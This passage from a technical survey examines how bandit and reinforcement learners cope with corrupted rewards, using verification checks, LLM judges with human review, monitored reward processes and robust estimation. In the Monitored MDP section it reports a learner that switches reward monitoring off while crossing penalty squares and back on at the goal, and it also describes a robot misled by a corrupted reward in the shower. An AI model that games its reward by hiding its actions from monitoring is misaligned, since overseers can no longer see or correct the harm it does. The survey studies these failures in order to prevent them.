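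A learner that sees the surrogate first can choose arms at random until the surrogate is 1, then check the clean reward for that round. This one check identifies the better arm. The learner loses q/2 per round on average and waits about 1/q rounds, so its expected regret is at most 1/2 however long the run is.

If the learner must decide on each check before seeing the surrogate, only a share q of its checks will be informative. When q is 1/(2B), the chance that none of its B checks is informative is at least one half, and its expected regret is at least T/(8B) for one of the two possible best arms. With 100 checks and 100,000 rounds, this lower bound is 125, out of a maximum possible regret of 500. A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding has a regret of at most 0.5. Lee and Kosorok also give a version in which the informative rewards are noisy.

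They tested the full algorithm in simulations with 8 arms, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 checks. It had clearly lower regret than versions that used only one of the two factors, and than learners that checked at random or used all their checks at the start. They then compared the algorithm with a version that used only decision relevance, on data from the video app Kuaishou. The surrogate was whether a user watched for more than seven seconds, and the true reward was the share of the video watched. Adjusting for the surrogate helped most when the learner could check 4–8% of rewards. With fewer checks, the starting phase used up most of the budget, and with many more, both versions had enough data. The prediction model was fitted on a separate part of the data, and the check budget does not include the true rewards used to fit it.

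### When the learner must discover where checks are informative

In the two-arm example, the learner knows in advance that a surrogate of 1 makes a check informative. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies a learner that has to discover which surrogate values do so. The learner chooses a configuration of an AI system, such as a prompt, and sees a cheap diagnostic of the result, which serves as the surrogate. It may then pay for a check, which is a trusted yes-or-no assessment. The assessment depends on the configuration for some diagnostic values and is a coin toss for all others.

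Suppose the diagnostic sorts results into four equally common groups, and assessments are informative in only one of them. A learner that doesn't know which one must spread its checks over all four, so it needs about four times as many as a learner that knows. This is structured reliability, where the learner has a short list of possible informative groups. If there are very many diagnostic values and any quarter of them could be the informative ones, the learner rarely sees the same value twice and cannot learn which to trust. It can only pool all its checks, which shrinks the visible gap between configurations to a quarter of its size, so it needs about sixteen times as many checks as a learner that knows which values are informative. Wu proved that no way of selecting checks improves on this rate.

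Wu compared two versions of Thompson sampling in simulations with 36 settings and 8,192 rounds. One version used a correct list of possible informative groups and reward patterns, and skipped results that could not be informative. The other ignored the diagnostic. With limits of 128, 512 and 2,048 checks, the first version's regret was 56%, 34% and 37% of the second's. However, the first version chose arms using a heuristic, and the design with a proven guarantee did much worse, with an average regret of 196 compared with 84. Waiting for informative results also takes time. When three quarters of results were uninformative, only about half the runs had used all 2,048 checks by the end.

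These gains depend on having the right model. When Wu shifted the rewards by 0.05 from the values in the model, the first version had 40% more regret than the second. A shift of 0.10 raised this to 80%.

Wu also replayed data from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, and this time had to fit the model. Fitted to 144 labels, the model predicted assessments worse than one that ignored the diagnostic. The policies that used it had 11.6 and 16.5 times the regret of Thompson sampling with uniform checks. A second replay, with 32 judges and 591 labels, also showed no improvement in regret. A later variant reduced regret by 42% in that replay, but Wu designed it after diagnosing the failure on the same data.

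The Audited Surrogate Bandit is less exposed to such errors. Poor predictions can also make it waste checks, but the corrected estimates it learns from remain unbiased. Wu's learners use the fitted model to interpret every assessment, so a wrong model also leads them to the wrong configuration.

### Choosing between systems with an LLM judge

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* uses the corrected estimate to choose between several versions of a service, such as customer-support chatbots. An LLM judge scores every case, and a human can review some of them. The aim is to find the best version at the lowest cost, within a given probability of error, so regret during the test does not count. A method that uses only the judge's scores can be wrong at least half the time, however many it collects, as in the mirrored pair of worlds.

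The algorithm in an earlier version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, PP-LUCB, repeats these steps:

1. It computes each arm's average corrected estimate and a confidence interval, which allows for uncertainty in both the judge's mean score and its mean error.
2. It runs one new case on the arm with the highest average and one on the strongest challenger, the other arm with the highest upper limit.
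3. After seeing each judge score, it requests a human review with a probability proportional to the judge's typical error on such cases, but never below a set minimum.
4. It stops when the leading arm's lower limit is above every other arm's upper limit.

In the paper's simulations, a judge score costs 1 and a human review costs 20. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the judge's predictions, the cheapest way to match 1,200 reviews per arm is to collect about 3,340 scores and 560 reviews, which costs 14,560 instead of 24,000. The number of reviews falls by about 53%, but the total cost falls by only 39% because the scores add to it.

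The proven guarantee is much weaker than this. Its intervals allow for the largest error the correction could produce, and a reviewed case can count ten times if the minimum chance of a review is 10%. With that minimum, the intervals would need about 40 times as many reviews as a method that reviewed every case and ignored the judge. Any evidence that the judge reduces the number of reviews needed therefore has to come from experiments.

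In simulations with four arms and a gap of 0.1, directing reviews to the judge's least reliable cases instead of reviewing at random lowered the average cost from 1,552 to 809. But separating the two best arms with the intervals in the proof would take about 2,000 scores from each, even if the judge's errors were known exactly. The simulated runs were far shorter, so the guarantee does not seem to apply to them.

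Tests on real tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | Arms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the priority of support tickets | 3 | Best arm in 40 of 40 runs, with 10% of cases reviewed |
| Choosing a way to route and classify tickets | 6 | One of the two tied best arms in 75% of runs with 6% reviewed, and 85% with 50% reviewed |
| Choosing a chatbot on the MT-Bench benchmark | 6 | Best arm in 32% of 40 runs |

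The first result is less impressive than it looks. All three arms were about equally accurate and differed mainly in a penalty for long answers, which the learner can calculate without human help. The reported 90% saving in review costs is relative to reviewing every case, so it just reflects the 10% review rate. On MT-Bench, where the best chatbots were close, the method did only about twice as well as guessing.

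The November 2026 version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* adds a way to share human labels between arms. If several arms handle the same case, one label may score all of them. For example, once a person has identified what a customer wanted, the learner can see which chatbots understood the request. The paper proves that sharing labels can reduce the amount of human labeling needed even if the judge's scores are useless.

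Suppose two classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. On 20% of questions only the better one is right, and on 10% only the other is. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label does not help compare them. The learner therefore needs labels only for the 30% of questions where they disagree. With about 710 questions and 210 labels, it can measure the difference in accuracy as precisely as it could with 1,200 separate labels for each classifier.

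This requires labels that apply to every arm. If a reviewer only says which of two answers is better, the learner cannot use that judgement to score a third answer.

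## What other side information reveals the true rewards?

A check reveals the true reward of the arm the learner just played. A learner can also get information about rewards it isn't collecting at the time, or know in advance how the corruption works. Either can make it possible to identify the best arm without checks, but only under certain assumptions about the corruption.

### Seeing a reward from another state

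The household robot that reads the maximum reward in the shower cannot discover the error, because it sees the shower's reward only while it stands there. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied decoupled feedback, in which the learner can see a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how useful showering is. At each step, the learner receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, or a blank if it cannot observe that reward from its current state.

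In this model, reports can be false only when the learner is in a corrupt state, whichever reward they describe. At most q states are corrupt.

The smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the learner sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With decoupled feedback, it sees both states' rewards from each state, and both times it sees 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table shows which states must be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

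| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row. Decoupled feedback rules out every row except the first, so the learner knows both true rewards.

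This works because the two states agree. If state 2 had reported 1 for state 1 and 0 for itself, the learner would know that one state was corrupt but would need a third state to tell which.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the learner can find every true reward if it can reach all the states and each state's reward is visible either from a safe state, which the learner knows is uncorrupted, or from more than 2q states. A report from a safe state is always true. If the reward is instead visible from n states, at most q of the reports are false, so at least n − q are true and give the same value. When n is more than 2q, n − q is more than q, so the true value is the most common one. With exactly 2q states, half could report one value and half another.

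If arm B has a fixed reward of 0.5 and two states may be corrupt, the learner needs reports from five states. Even if both corrupt states report 0.7, the other three form a majority reporting 0.5. With random rewards, the states' averages would not match exactly, but the learner could take their median. If at most q states are corrupt, the median of more than 2q averages always lies within the range of the uncorrupted ones.

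In the proof, the learner moves at random until it has seen every reward from every state that reveals it. This can take extremely long if the states are far apart, but the expected time is finite and does not depend on T. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent's regret therefore grows more slowly than T, whereas with ordinary feedback it could be close to the highest possible.

### When the reports share a bias

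Assuming that at most q states are corrupt is reasonable for faulty sensors, since a short circuit in the shower does not affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. However, an error in the original judgement can affect every state. Suppose that the learner hears about arm B in five rooms, but all five reports come from one person who overrates it by 0.2. The reports all give 0.7, when the true reward is 0.5. All five states are therefore corrupt, and a learner that assumed q = 2 would be certain of the wrong value. If every state may be corrupt in the same way, the no-free-lunch theorem still applies.

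Everitt and colleagues used the 2q condition to compare several sources of information about rewards. A person in a laboratory can evaluate any situation a robot might face, so the laboratory is a safe state if the evaluations are accurate. A robot that learns values from stories can hear about the same situation in many places, but the stories may share a bias.

Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one example, a robot tries to learn which of two states a person prefers, but the person's actions matter only in state 2. The robot always sees the person choose the action that favours state 2, either because the person prefers that state or because the robot's sensors misread the action there. State 1 provides no evidence about the preference, so the robot cannot tell which explanation is right. If it considers a sensor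 error less likely, it stays in state 2, which may be the wrong choice.

### Undoing a known distortion

A learner that knows exactly how corruption changes each arm's mean reward may be able to reverse the change. In *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017) study this problem for recommender systems whose users deliberately randomize their feedback.

Survey researchers use the same technique for sensitive questions. Suppose each user tosses a fair coin in private before saying whether they liked a recommendation. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. It is impossible to tell whether any one answer is true, but the coin's odds imply that 75% of answers are true on average.

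If the learner knows the probability p₀ that a true reward of 0 appears as 0 and the probability p₁ that a true reward of 1 appears as 1, it can estimate the true mean reward by subtracting 1 − p₀ from the observed mean and dividing the result by p₀ + p₁ − 1. The same formula corrects an LLM judge's scores for known error rates.

In the coin example the slope is 0.5, so arm A's mean changes from 0.6 to 0.55 and arm B's stays at 0.5. To recover the true means, the learner subtracts 0.25 from each observed mean and doubles the result.

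Doubling the result also doubles the noise, so the learner needs four times as many samples. In general, the number of samples is proportional to 1/slope². The table applies this to the 1,200 samples per arm that the learner needs for a 1% error with clean rewards.

| Share of true answers | Slope | Samples per arm | Regret from playing arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,900 | 190 |
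| 75% | 0.5 | 4,800 | 480 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | |

At 50%, the answers are independent of the true rewards. Below 50%, the slope is negative and the answers are informative again. A source that always reports the opposite of the true reward does no harm if the learner knows this, because the learner can reverse every answer without adding noise.

Stronger privacy requires a slope closer to 0. If each answer can be at most r times as likely under one true reward as under the other, the largest possible slope is (r − 1)/(r + 1). In the coin example, r = 3. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) has the square of this slope in its regret bound for arms whose mean rewards change over time.

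The distortion may differ between arms. If the learner knows that corruption turns 40% of arm B's zeros into ones and does not affect arm A, it can correct arm B's observed mean from 0.7 to 0.5 and choose arm A.

Gajane and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often a learner must play an inferior arm if it does well on every such problem. Over a long run of T rounds, the bound is about (log T)/KL, where KL is the divergence between the arm's observed rewards and what they would be if the arm were as good as the best one. If arm B's true mean were 0.6, its observed mean would be 0.76. The learner has to distinguish 0.7 from 0.76, which takes about 1,230 plays of arm B over 100,000 rounds, compared with about 560 on clean data. This calculation does not use arm A's observed mean.

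They also adapted kl-UCB and Thompson sampling to match the bound over long runs. The kl-UCB version finds the highest true mean consistent with each arm's observed rewards and plays the arm with the highest value. The Thompson sampling version draws a plausible observed mean for each arm, converts it into a true mean and plays the arm with the highest result.

Both algorithms require an invertible map from true to observed means. If the map sent 0.5 and 0.6 to the same value, no amount of data would distinguish them. The learner must also have the right map. Arm B's observed mean of 0.7 would fit a true mean of 0.6 if corruption changed only 25% of its zeros, so the learner can be sure arm A is better only if it knows the share of zeros changed is above 25%. Checks would reveal that share, but more plays of arm B would not.

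### Playing one arm and seeing several

Sometimes one play reveals the rewards of several arms. For example, a user's response to one advertisement may show whether they would have liked a similar one. A feedback graph represents this by connecting two arms if playing either one reveals both rewards. The independence number α is the size of the largest set of arms with no connections between them. If the graph has no connections, α is K, as in an ordinary bandit. If all the arms are connected to each other, every play reveals every reward and α is 1.

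Lu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Stochastic Graphical Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed a version of BARBAR for feedback graphs, called Elise. At the start of each epoch, it chooses the arms to play as follows:

1. It picks the arm with the smallest estimated gap.
2. It removes this arm and all its neighbours from the list of candidates.
3. It repeats these two steps until the list is empty.

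During the epoch, Elise plays only the arms it has picked. It draws them at random in the same way as BARBAR and uses every reward it observes to update its estimates. Each unpicked arm has a picked neighbour whose estimated gap is no larger than its own, so in expectation, Elise observes the unpicked arm's reward at least as often as BARBAR would plan to. Since no two picked arms are connected, there are at most α of them.

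For fixed gaps, Lu and colleagues proved that with high probability the regret against a weak attacker is of order

α·log K·log T + αC

Suppose there are 12 advertisements in three groups of four, with connections only within each group. Then α is 3, and the corruption term falls from order 12C to order 3C.

They also found a possible error in BARBAR's proof, which assumes that estimated gaps never exceed 1. BARBAR divides each arm's total observed reward by its planned number of plays, so the average can be too high if the arm gets more plays than planned. Elise divides by the actual number of observations. The leading constant in Elise's bound is over 500 times smaller than BARBAR's. But with arms A and B and no side observations, Elise would still split its plays equally for all 100,000 rounds.

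In simulations with ten arms and two million rounds, an attacker with a budget of about 14,500 replaced the best arms' rewards with zeros whenever the learner was about to see them. This attacker is stronger than the one in the theorem. Elise had lower regret than an algorithm designed for uncorrupted feedback graphs and one designed for fully adversarial rewards, and its regret fell as the graph gained connections.

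These extra observations reduce the loss from exploration, but they do not correct a permanent bias. If arm B's observed mean is always 0.7, a learner that sees both arms in every round still settles on arm B and loses about 10,000. In Lu and colleagues' model, an arm's observed reward in a round is the same whichever neighbour reveals it. With decoupled feedback, the learner may see a different value from each state, so it can compare them and detect a false one. The limit on corruption also gives little protection against an attacker that changes many rewards at once, because C counts only the largest change in each round.

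### Free observations of other arms

Clean side observations can solve the problem even if every reward from the learner's own plays is corrupted. In *Bandits with Side Observations*, Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018) study an uncorrupted bandit in which the learner occasionally sees another arm's reward without playing it. They prove that the learner's regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it plays.

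Suppose an attacker controls all the rewards from the learner's own plays, but the learner also gets one free clean observation of each arm every ten rounds. It always plays the arm with the higher average in the free observations. After m observations of each arm, it chooses wrongly with probability at most exp(−mΔ²). The total expected regret is therefore at most

10Δ·Σ exp(−mΔ²) ≈ 10/Δ

where the sum runs over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For arms A and B this is about 100 over any number of rounds. Unlike with ordinary checks, the learner can learn about arm B while playing arm A.

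Free observations every 100 rounds instead of every ten would raise this limit to about 1,000. A learner whose own rewards are also clean can do much better by using both sources. Degenne and colleagues gave an algorithm with regret of order Σ log(1/f)/Δ(a), where f is the share of rounds with a free observation, and proved that this rate is nearly the best possible. When f is 1%, the regret is about 46 for arms A and B, ignoring constants.

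### Rewards that are visible only some of the time

In many real settings, the learner can see its rewards only under certain conditions. A household robot might get feedback only while its owner is at home or when it is near a working sensor. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a monitor to an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor determines whether the learner sees each reward. It has its own states, which the learner may be able to change, for example by pressing a button. Monitoring may also carry a penalty. The true rewards do not depend on the monitor, so spilling water is equally bad whether or not the robot sees the reward for it.

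A learner that counts missing rewards as 0 can make serious mistakes. Suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row. A round trip between the left and middle rooms gives rewards of −10 one way and +2 the other, while a round trip between the middle and right rooms gives −1 and +1. If the robot can turn reward monitoring off for the −10 step and on for the +2 step, the left-hand trip appears to be worth 2. The robot would then prefer it to the right-hand trip, even though the left-hand trip is really worth −8 and the right-hand trip is worth 0.

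Parisi and colleagues tested this on a small grid where reaching the goal earned 1, some squares had a penalty of 10, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2 from the reward. A learner that counted missing rewards as 0 crossed the penalty squares unmonitored, then turned monitoring on when it reached the goal. Another learner skipped every update with a missing reward, so it never learned that it could move around without monitoring. The successful method kept an average of the visible rewards for each state and action, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. It found the best policy in all three versions of the task, but took up to twice as long as a learner that saw every reward.

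This method provably converges to the best policy if the learner can keep returning to every state, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor is truthful, meaning it either shows the true reward or hides it. The guarantee therefore does not cover false rewards. For example, cutting rewards off at −1 and +1 would make the two round trips look equally good.

The averages are also correct only if the chance of hiding a reward does not depend on its value. If a monitor showed arm B's ones and hid its zeros, every visible reward would be true but their average would be 1. An advertising system that receives a message only when someone clicks has this problem. If no messages get lost, it can count a missing message as 0. If it knows what share gets lost, it can correct for the loss as it would for any other known distortion.

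Finding out when rewards are visible also requires a different kind of exploration. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, where the learner sees the coins' values only after pressing a button. A learner that assumes the best about unknown rewards treats both coins as equally valuable, so it keeps taking the nearer one. It never presses the button, because that appears to waste time.

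In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by setting aside some episodes for finding rewards the learner has not yet seen. The bound on the number of steps for which their algorithm performs poorly grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. They proved that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. If arms A and B showed their rewards in only 5% of plays, seeing 1,200 rewards from each would take 24,000 plays per arm and add 2,400 to the regret. Their algorithm outperformed the previous best method on 43 of 48 test problems and did about equally well on the other five.

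Some rewards may never be visible, so after enough failed attempts to see one, the algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues assumes that it has the lowest possible value. This gives the highest guaranteed total reward, but it does not minimize the worst-case regret. Suppose that arm B's mean is known to be 0.5 and arm A's reward is never visible, so its mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Always playing arm B guarantees an average of 0.5 per round, but loses 0.5 per round compared with the best arm if arm A's mean is 1. Tossing a coin each round to choose between the arms loses at most 0.25 per round on average.

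To do better, the learner has to infer the hidden reward from similar situations. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation, which predicts rewards from a state's features, to generalize from monitored states to unmonitored ones. For example, a robot that gets negative feedback for spilling water while washing dishes could learn not to spill it while watering plants. This works only if the features that predict rewards in monitored states also predict them in unmonitored ones.

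## When does a clean reward achieve what a better robust estimator cannot?

A better robust estimator gets more information from the rewards the learner already has. A clean reward can let the learner distinguish between two possible worlds that produce the same corrupted rewards, which no estimator can do from those rewards alone. This difference matters most when more than half of the data are false.

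### When most of the data are false

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a share α of the points are real and the rest can be anything. If α is at most one half, no method can reliably return a single accurate estimate. Suppose an arm's true rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner sees half its rewards centred on 2 and half centred on 5. The data are the same whichever half is real. An estimate of 2 is off by 3 if the true mean is 5, and an estimate of 3.5 is off by 1.5 in either case.

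The learner can still narrow the mean down to 2 or 5. More generally, list-decodable estimation returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. The list needs about 1/α entries, because an attacker can arrange the data in 1/α equal groups that all look real. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returns a list of about that length, and its best entry is within order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean, where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. False points that resemble real ones cannot move the estimate far, and the algorithm can separate those that look very different.

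In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few clean points. Choosing from m candidates takes on the order of log m clean points. In the example above, one clean reward is closer to the right candidate 93% of the time, and the average of three is closer 99.5% of the time. Those three rewards alone would estimate the mean only to within about 0.6.

This example is unusually easy because the two groups are far apart. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) proved that the best possible error for Gaussian data is of order √(log(1/α)) with a list of about 1/α candidates. If the learner knows only that the variance is bounded, the best possible error is close to 1/√α. When α is 10%, the Gaussian error is about 1.5 standard deviations, ignoring constants, while a single clean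 reward is typically off by only 1 standard deviation. In the worst case, the list therefore doesn't help the learner estimate the mean of one arm.

Corrupted data are more useful when the learner has to estimate many numbers at once. With d numbers and k clean points, the clean average has a total error of about √(d/k), which is 10 for 10,000 numbers and 100 points. The error of the list of candidate estimates computed from the corrupted data does not depend on d. For one class of prediction problems, Charikar and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to 1/√α after a single clean point, where α is the fraction of the data that is uncorrupted. Without the corrupted data, the same argument gives a bound proportional to √d, so the corrupted data help if d is larger than 1/α.

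Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can be much more accurate. For Gaussian data, an error of e requires a list whose length L is exponential in log²(1/α)/e², whatever the number of dimensions. The learner then uses its clean points to choose from the list:

1. It takes two candidates that are at least 4e apart, projects the clean points onto the line through them, and averages the results.
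2. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the average wins.
3. After comparing all such pairs, the learner returns any candidate that has won every comparison.

Each comparison involves only the noise along one line, so the number of dimensions does not matter. With k clean points, a candidate within e of the true mean loses a given comparison with probability at most exp(−ke²/2). On the order of (log L)/e² clean points are therefore enough for that candidate to win all its comparisons. Any other undefeated candidate is less than 4e from that candidate, and so within 5e of the true mean.

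Without the list, the same accuracy would take about d/e² clean points. The list therefore saves clean points once d exceeds about log²(1/α)/e², which is 530 when α is 10% and e is 0.1, ignoring constants. But the algorithm needs a number of corrupted points exponential in L, which at this accuracy is far more than any real dataset contains.

### Several answers from each source

Corrupted data also reveal more if each source answers several questions. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a large set of items that are each good or bad, and reviewers who each rate r items chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers are reliable, and get each item wrong independently with probability at most p. The other reviewers may coordinate to mislead the learner. If

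α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

the learner can recover nearly all the items from the reviews and a fixed number of verified items, which does not grow with the total. When reliable reviewers make no mistakes and each rates ten items, just over 1 in 1,024 of the reviewers must be reliable. If they get 10% of items wrong, this rises to about 1 in 357.

Suppose the reliable reviewers make no mistakes. Any r items have 2^r possible combinations of ratings, and the correct one makes up more than 1/2^r of the reviews for these items. The learner can rule out every combination with a smaller share, and there must be at least one. Doing this for every set of r items leaves only a few overall answers that differ substantially, and the learner uses the verified items to choose between them. In the simplest case, the reviews show that any two items are either both good or both bad, so verifying one item determines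 the ratings of all the others.

At the threshold, the unreliable reviewers can make every combination of ratings equally common, so the reviews contain no information. When each reviewer gives one rating (r = 1) and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold is one half. A bandit learner that sees one reward per play is in this situation. If half of an arm's rewards may be false, an observed mean of 0.5 is consistent with any true mean from 0 to 1. A learner that knew which user supplied each reward might do better if each user were either consistently reliable or consistently unreliable. However, Meister and Valiant's method needs more than n^r reviewers for n items, which is more than 10²⁰ reviewers for 100 items and ten ratings per reviewer.

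### When the learner chooses what to observe

These results assume that a share α of the relevant data is real. In a bandit, the real share over the whole run may differ greatly from the share for any one arm, because the learner decides how often to play each. In the log T attack on UCB, the attacker changed about 220 of 100,000 rewards, so 99.8% were real. But about 60% of arm A's rewards were false, too many for a median or trimmed mean to correct.

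Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, found the same problem when rewards depend on the situation. If one type of visitor makes up 1% of a website's traffic, an attacker that can choose which 1% of rewards to corrupt can falsify everything the learner sees about that type. They also studied corruption that strikes each round independently with probability ε below one half. Their algorithm's regret on true rewards is then of order

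σε√(K·log(1/ε))·T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T, where σ measures the noise. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. With two arms, σ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the main term is about 1,500 over 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. It keeps growing in proportion to T, however much data the learner collects.

A list of possible answers is also of limited use to a learner that has to act. Suppose it knows that arm B's mean is 0.5 and that arm A's is either 0.4 or 0.6. The list contains the true answer, but the learner still can't tell which arm to play. About 230 checks of arm A would identify the better arm with a 1% chance of error. Without the list, the learner would need about 460 checks of each arm, so the list obtained from the corrupted data reduces the total number of checks by three quarters.

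### The break-even for a corruption budget

When most rewards are real, the learner can estimate each mean from the corrupted rewards alone, and the question is how many clean ones it takes to do better. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, answer this for data in which each sample has its own known probability of being false. For bounded values, the best possible squared error in the worst case is of order

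min over t of 1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of samples whose probability of being false is at most t. The learner can achieve this by averaging those samples and discarding the rest.

Suppose a learner has 100 clean rewards, 10,000 that are each false with probability 2%, and 100,000 that are each false with probability 10%. The clean rewards alone give a squared error of about 0.01. Adding the second group reduces the error to about 0.0005, but adding the third raises it back to about 0.01, so the learner should ignore the third group even though it is the largest.

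With B clean rewards and T rewards that are false with probability ε, the choice is between 1/B and about 1/T + ε². If ε² is much larger than 1/T, the clean rewards are better once B exceeds 1/ε². Combining the two sources improves on the better one by a constant factor at most. A corruption budget C over T rounds corresponds to ε = C/T, which puts the break-even at

B = (T/C)²

The regret bound of order min{C, T/√B} for Secure-BARBAR gives the same result, since its second term is smaller than the first only when B is above (T/C)². For 100,000 rounds the figures are:

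| Corruption budget C | Break-even number of checks |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 316 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 |

When C is below √T (about 316), the break-even exceeds the number of rounds. A corruption budget this small shifts an average over the whole run by less than 1/√T, about the size of the noise, so checks have little to correct.

The small figures cannot be taken literally, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Twenty-five checks give about 12 clean rewards per arm, and with that many, arm B looks better than arm A about 31% of the time. A learner that committed to whichever arm looked better would lose about 3,100 on average, which is less than 10,000 but still far above ordinary regret.

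Rangi and colleagues' full bound is weaker still. For two arms and error probabilities of 1%, the factors left out above multiply T/√B by about 76. This raises the break-even point about 5,800-fold, to 146,000 checks at C = 20,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any benefit from checks in a run of this length, even with a fifth of all the reward at stake.

For a given gap, the formula can overstate how large C must be before checks are worth having. A learner that knows the gap between arms A and B is 0.1 needs about 1,380 checks to keep its regret below 79, whatever C is. Without checks, its regret would be at least C/2 in one of two worlds, so the checks are worth having once C is above about 158. The formula gives a threshold of 2,700 because it covers the hardest gaps.

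The break-even calculation also assumes that regret without checks is of order C. Against a strong attacker with an unknown budget, the best known bound is of order C², which lowers the break-even to (T/C²)². At C = 100, the break-even falls from a million checks to 100, again ignoring constants. But a learner that does not know C cannot tell whether to rely on its checks or on all its rewards.

### The two approaches compared

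The table assumes that checks return the true reward and that the learner can check any arm it plays.

| Corruption | What robust estimation achieves | What checks add | What robust estimation must assume | What checks must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small C, below about √T | Ordinary regret plus order C | Little in the worst case, but they can remove the C term when the gap is large | A weak attacker, or a known C | Enough checks to separate the arms |
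| Large C, proportional to T | Regret proportional to T in the worst case | Order log T regret with order log T checks for given gaps, or order T√(K/B) with B checks | No limit on C this high is enough | Enough checks for the gap |
| Contamination rate below the limit for the gap | Order log T regret, with more samples | Fewer samples, and no need to know the rate | A known limit on the rate that holds for every arm | Checks cheap enough to justify the saving |
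| Contamination rate above that limit | Cannot reliably find the best arm | Make the best arm identifiable | Further knowledge of the rewards or the corruption | Enough checks for the gap |
| Fixed distortion | Nothing, unless the learner knows how to reverse it | Reveal the true means, or measure the distortion | A known, reversible distortion | A stable distortion, if the learner goes on using corrupted rewards |

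For rewards of 0 and 1, the limit in the third and fourth rows is the gap of ε/(1 − ε) that contamination can hide. Arms A and B show how much the value of a check changes at this limit. At 5% contamination, explore-then-commit has a regret of about 1,270 without checks and 260 with about 5,200 checks. The checks reduce regret by about 1,010, so they are worthwhile only if the penalty per check is less than about 0.2 units of reward.

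At 10%, any learner without checks has a worst-case regret of at least 5,000, but the same 5,200 checks still reduce the regret to 260. They save about 4,740, so they are worth up to 0.9 each. Collecting more corrupted rewards was a reasonable alternative at 5%, but it would not help at 10%.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that a learner needs a limit on the contamination rate to achieve logarithmic regret. Checks can also supply this limit. Corrupted rewards alone do not reveal it, but checking a random sample of the observed rewards shows directly how often they are false.

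### When the checks are wrong too

In practice, a check may be a human label, a second measurement or a longer follow-up, and any of these can be wrong. The harm depends on whether the errors differ between arms. If a reviewer misreads one label in ten at random, regardless of the arm, the better arm still looks better and the learner only needs more checks, just as it does when users randomize their feedback. If a reviewer overrates every arm by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

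Errors that favour one arm are more serious. Suppose a share ν of the checks is false, and the false ones are always 0 for arm A and always 1 for arm B. The observed gap is then

0.6(1 − ν) − [0.5(1 − ν) + ν] = 0.1 − 1.1ν

The table gives the number of checks the learner needs for a total error of 1%.

| Share of checks that are false | Observed gap | Checks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 1,200 |
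| 2% | 0.078 | 1,970 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 5,900 |
| 8% | 0.012 | 83,000 |
| 10% | −0.010 | No number is enough |

At 8%, the learner would need more checks than there are rounds. Above about 9.1%, the checks have the same identifiability problem as the corrupted rewards.

In the formula of Chaudhuri and colleagues, if every sample is false with probability at least ν, including the supposedly clean ones, then N(t) is zero for any t below ν. More checks therefore cannot bring the error below order ν.

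The break-even changes too. Checks that are false with probability ν improve on rewards that are false with probability ε only if ν is smaller than ε, and the number required becomes about

1/(ε² − ν²)

When ε is 20% and ν is 5%, this number is 27, compared with 25 for perfect labels, so even fairly poor labels work almost as well. When ε is 1% and ν is 0.9%, it is about 53,000, compared with 10,000 for perfect labels. Imperfect labels are therefore most useful against heavy corruption, and they have to be very accurate when corruption is light.

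If the learner knows only that each arm's checked mean may be off by up to b, it cannot be sure to rank two arms correctly when their true means differ by less than 2b. Secure-ETC may then commit to an arm almost 2b worse than the best, for a regret of up to 2bT, which is 2,000 when b is 0.01 and T is 100,000 rounds. Its regret is still of order log T if every gap is larger than 2b.

A second opinion on each check cannot reveal a bias that both reviewers share. Measuring that bias requires a source without it, such as the eventual outcome for a patient or customer.

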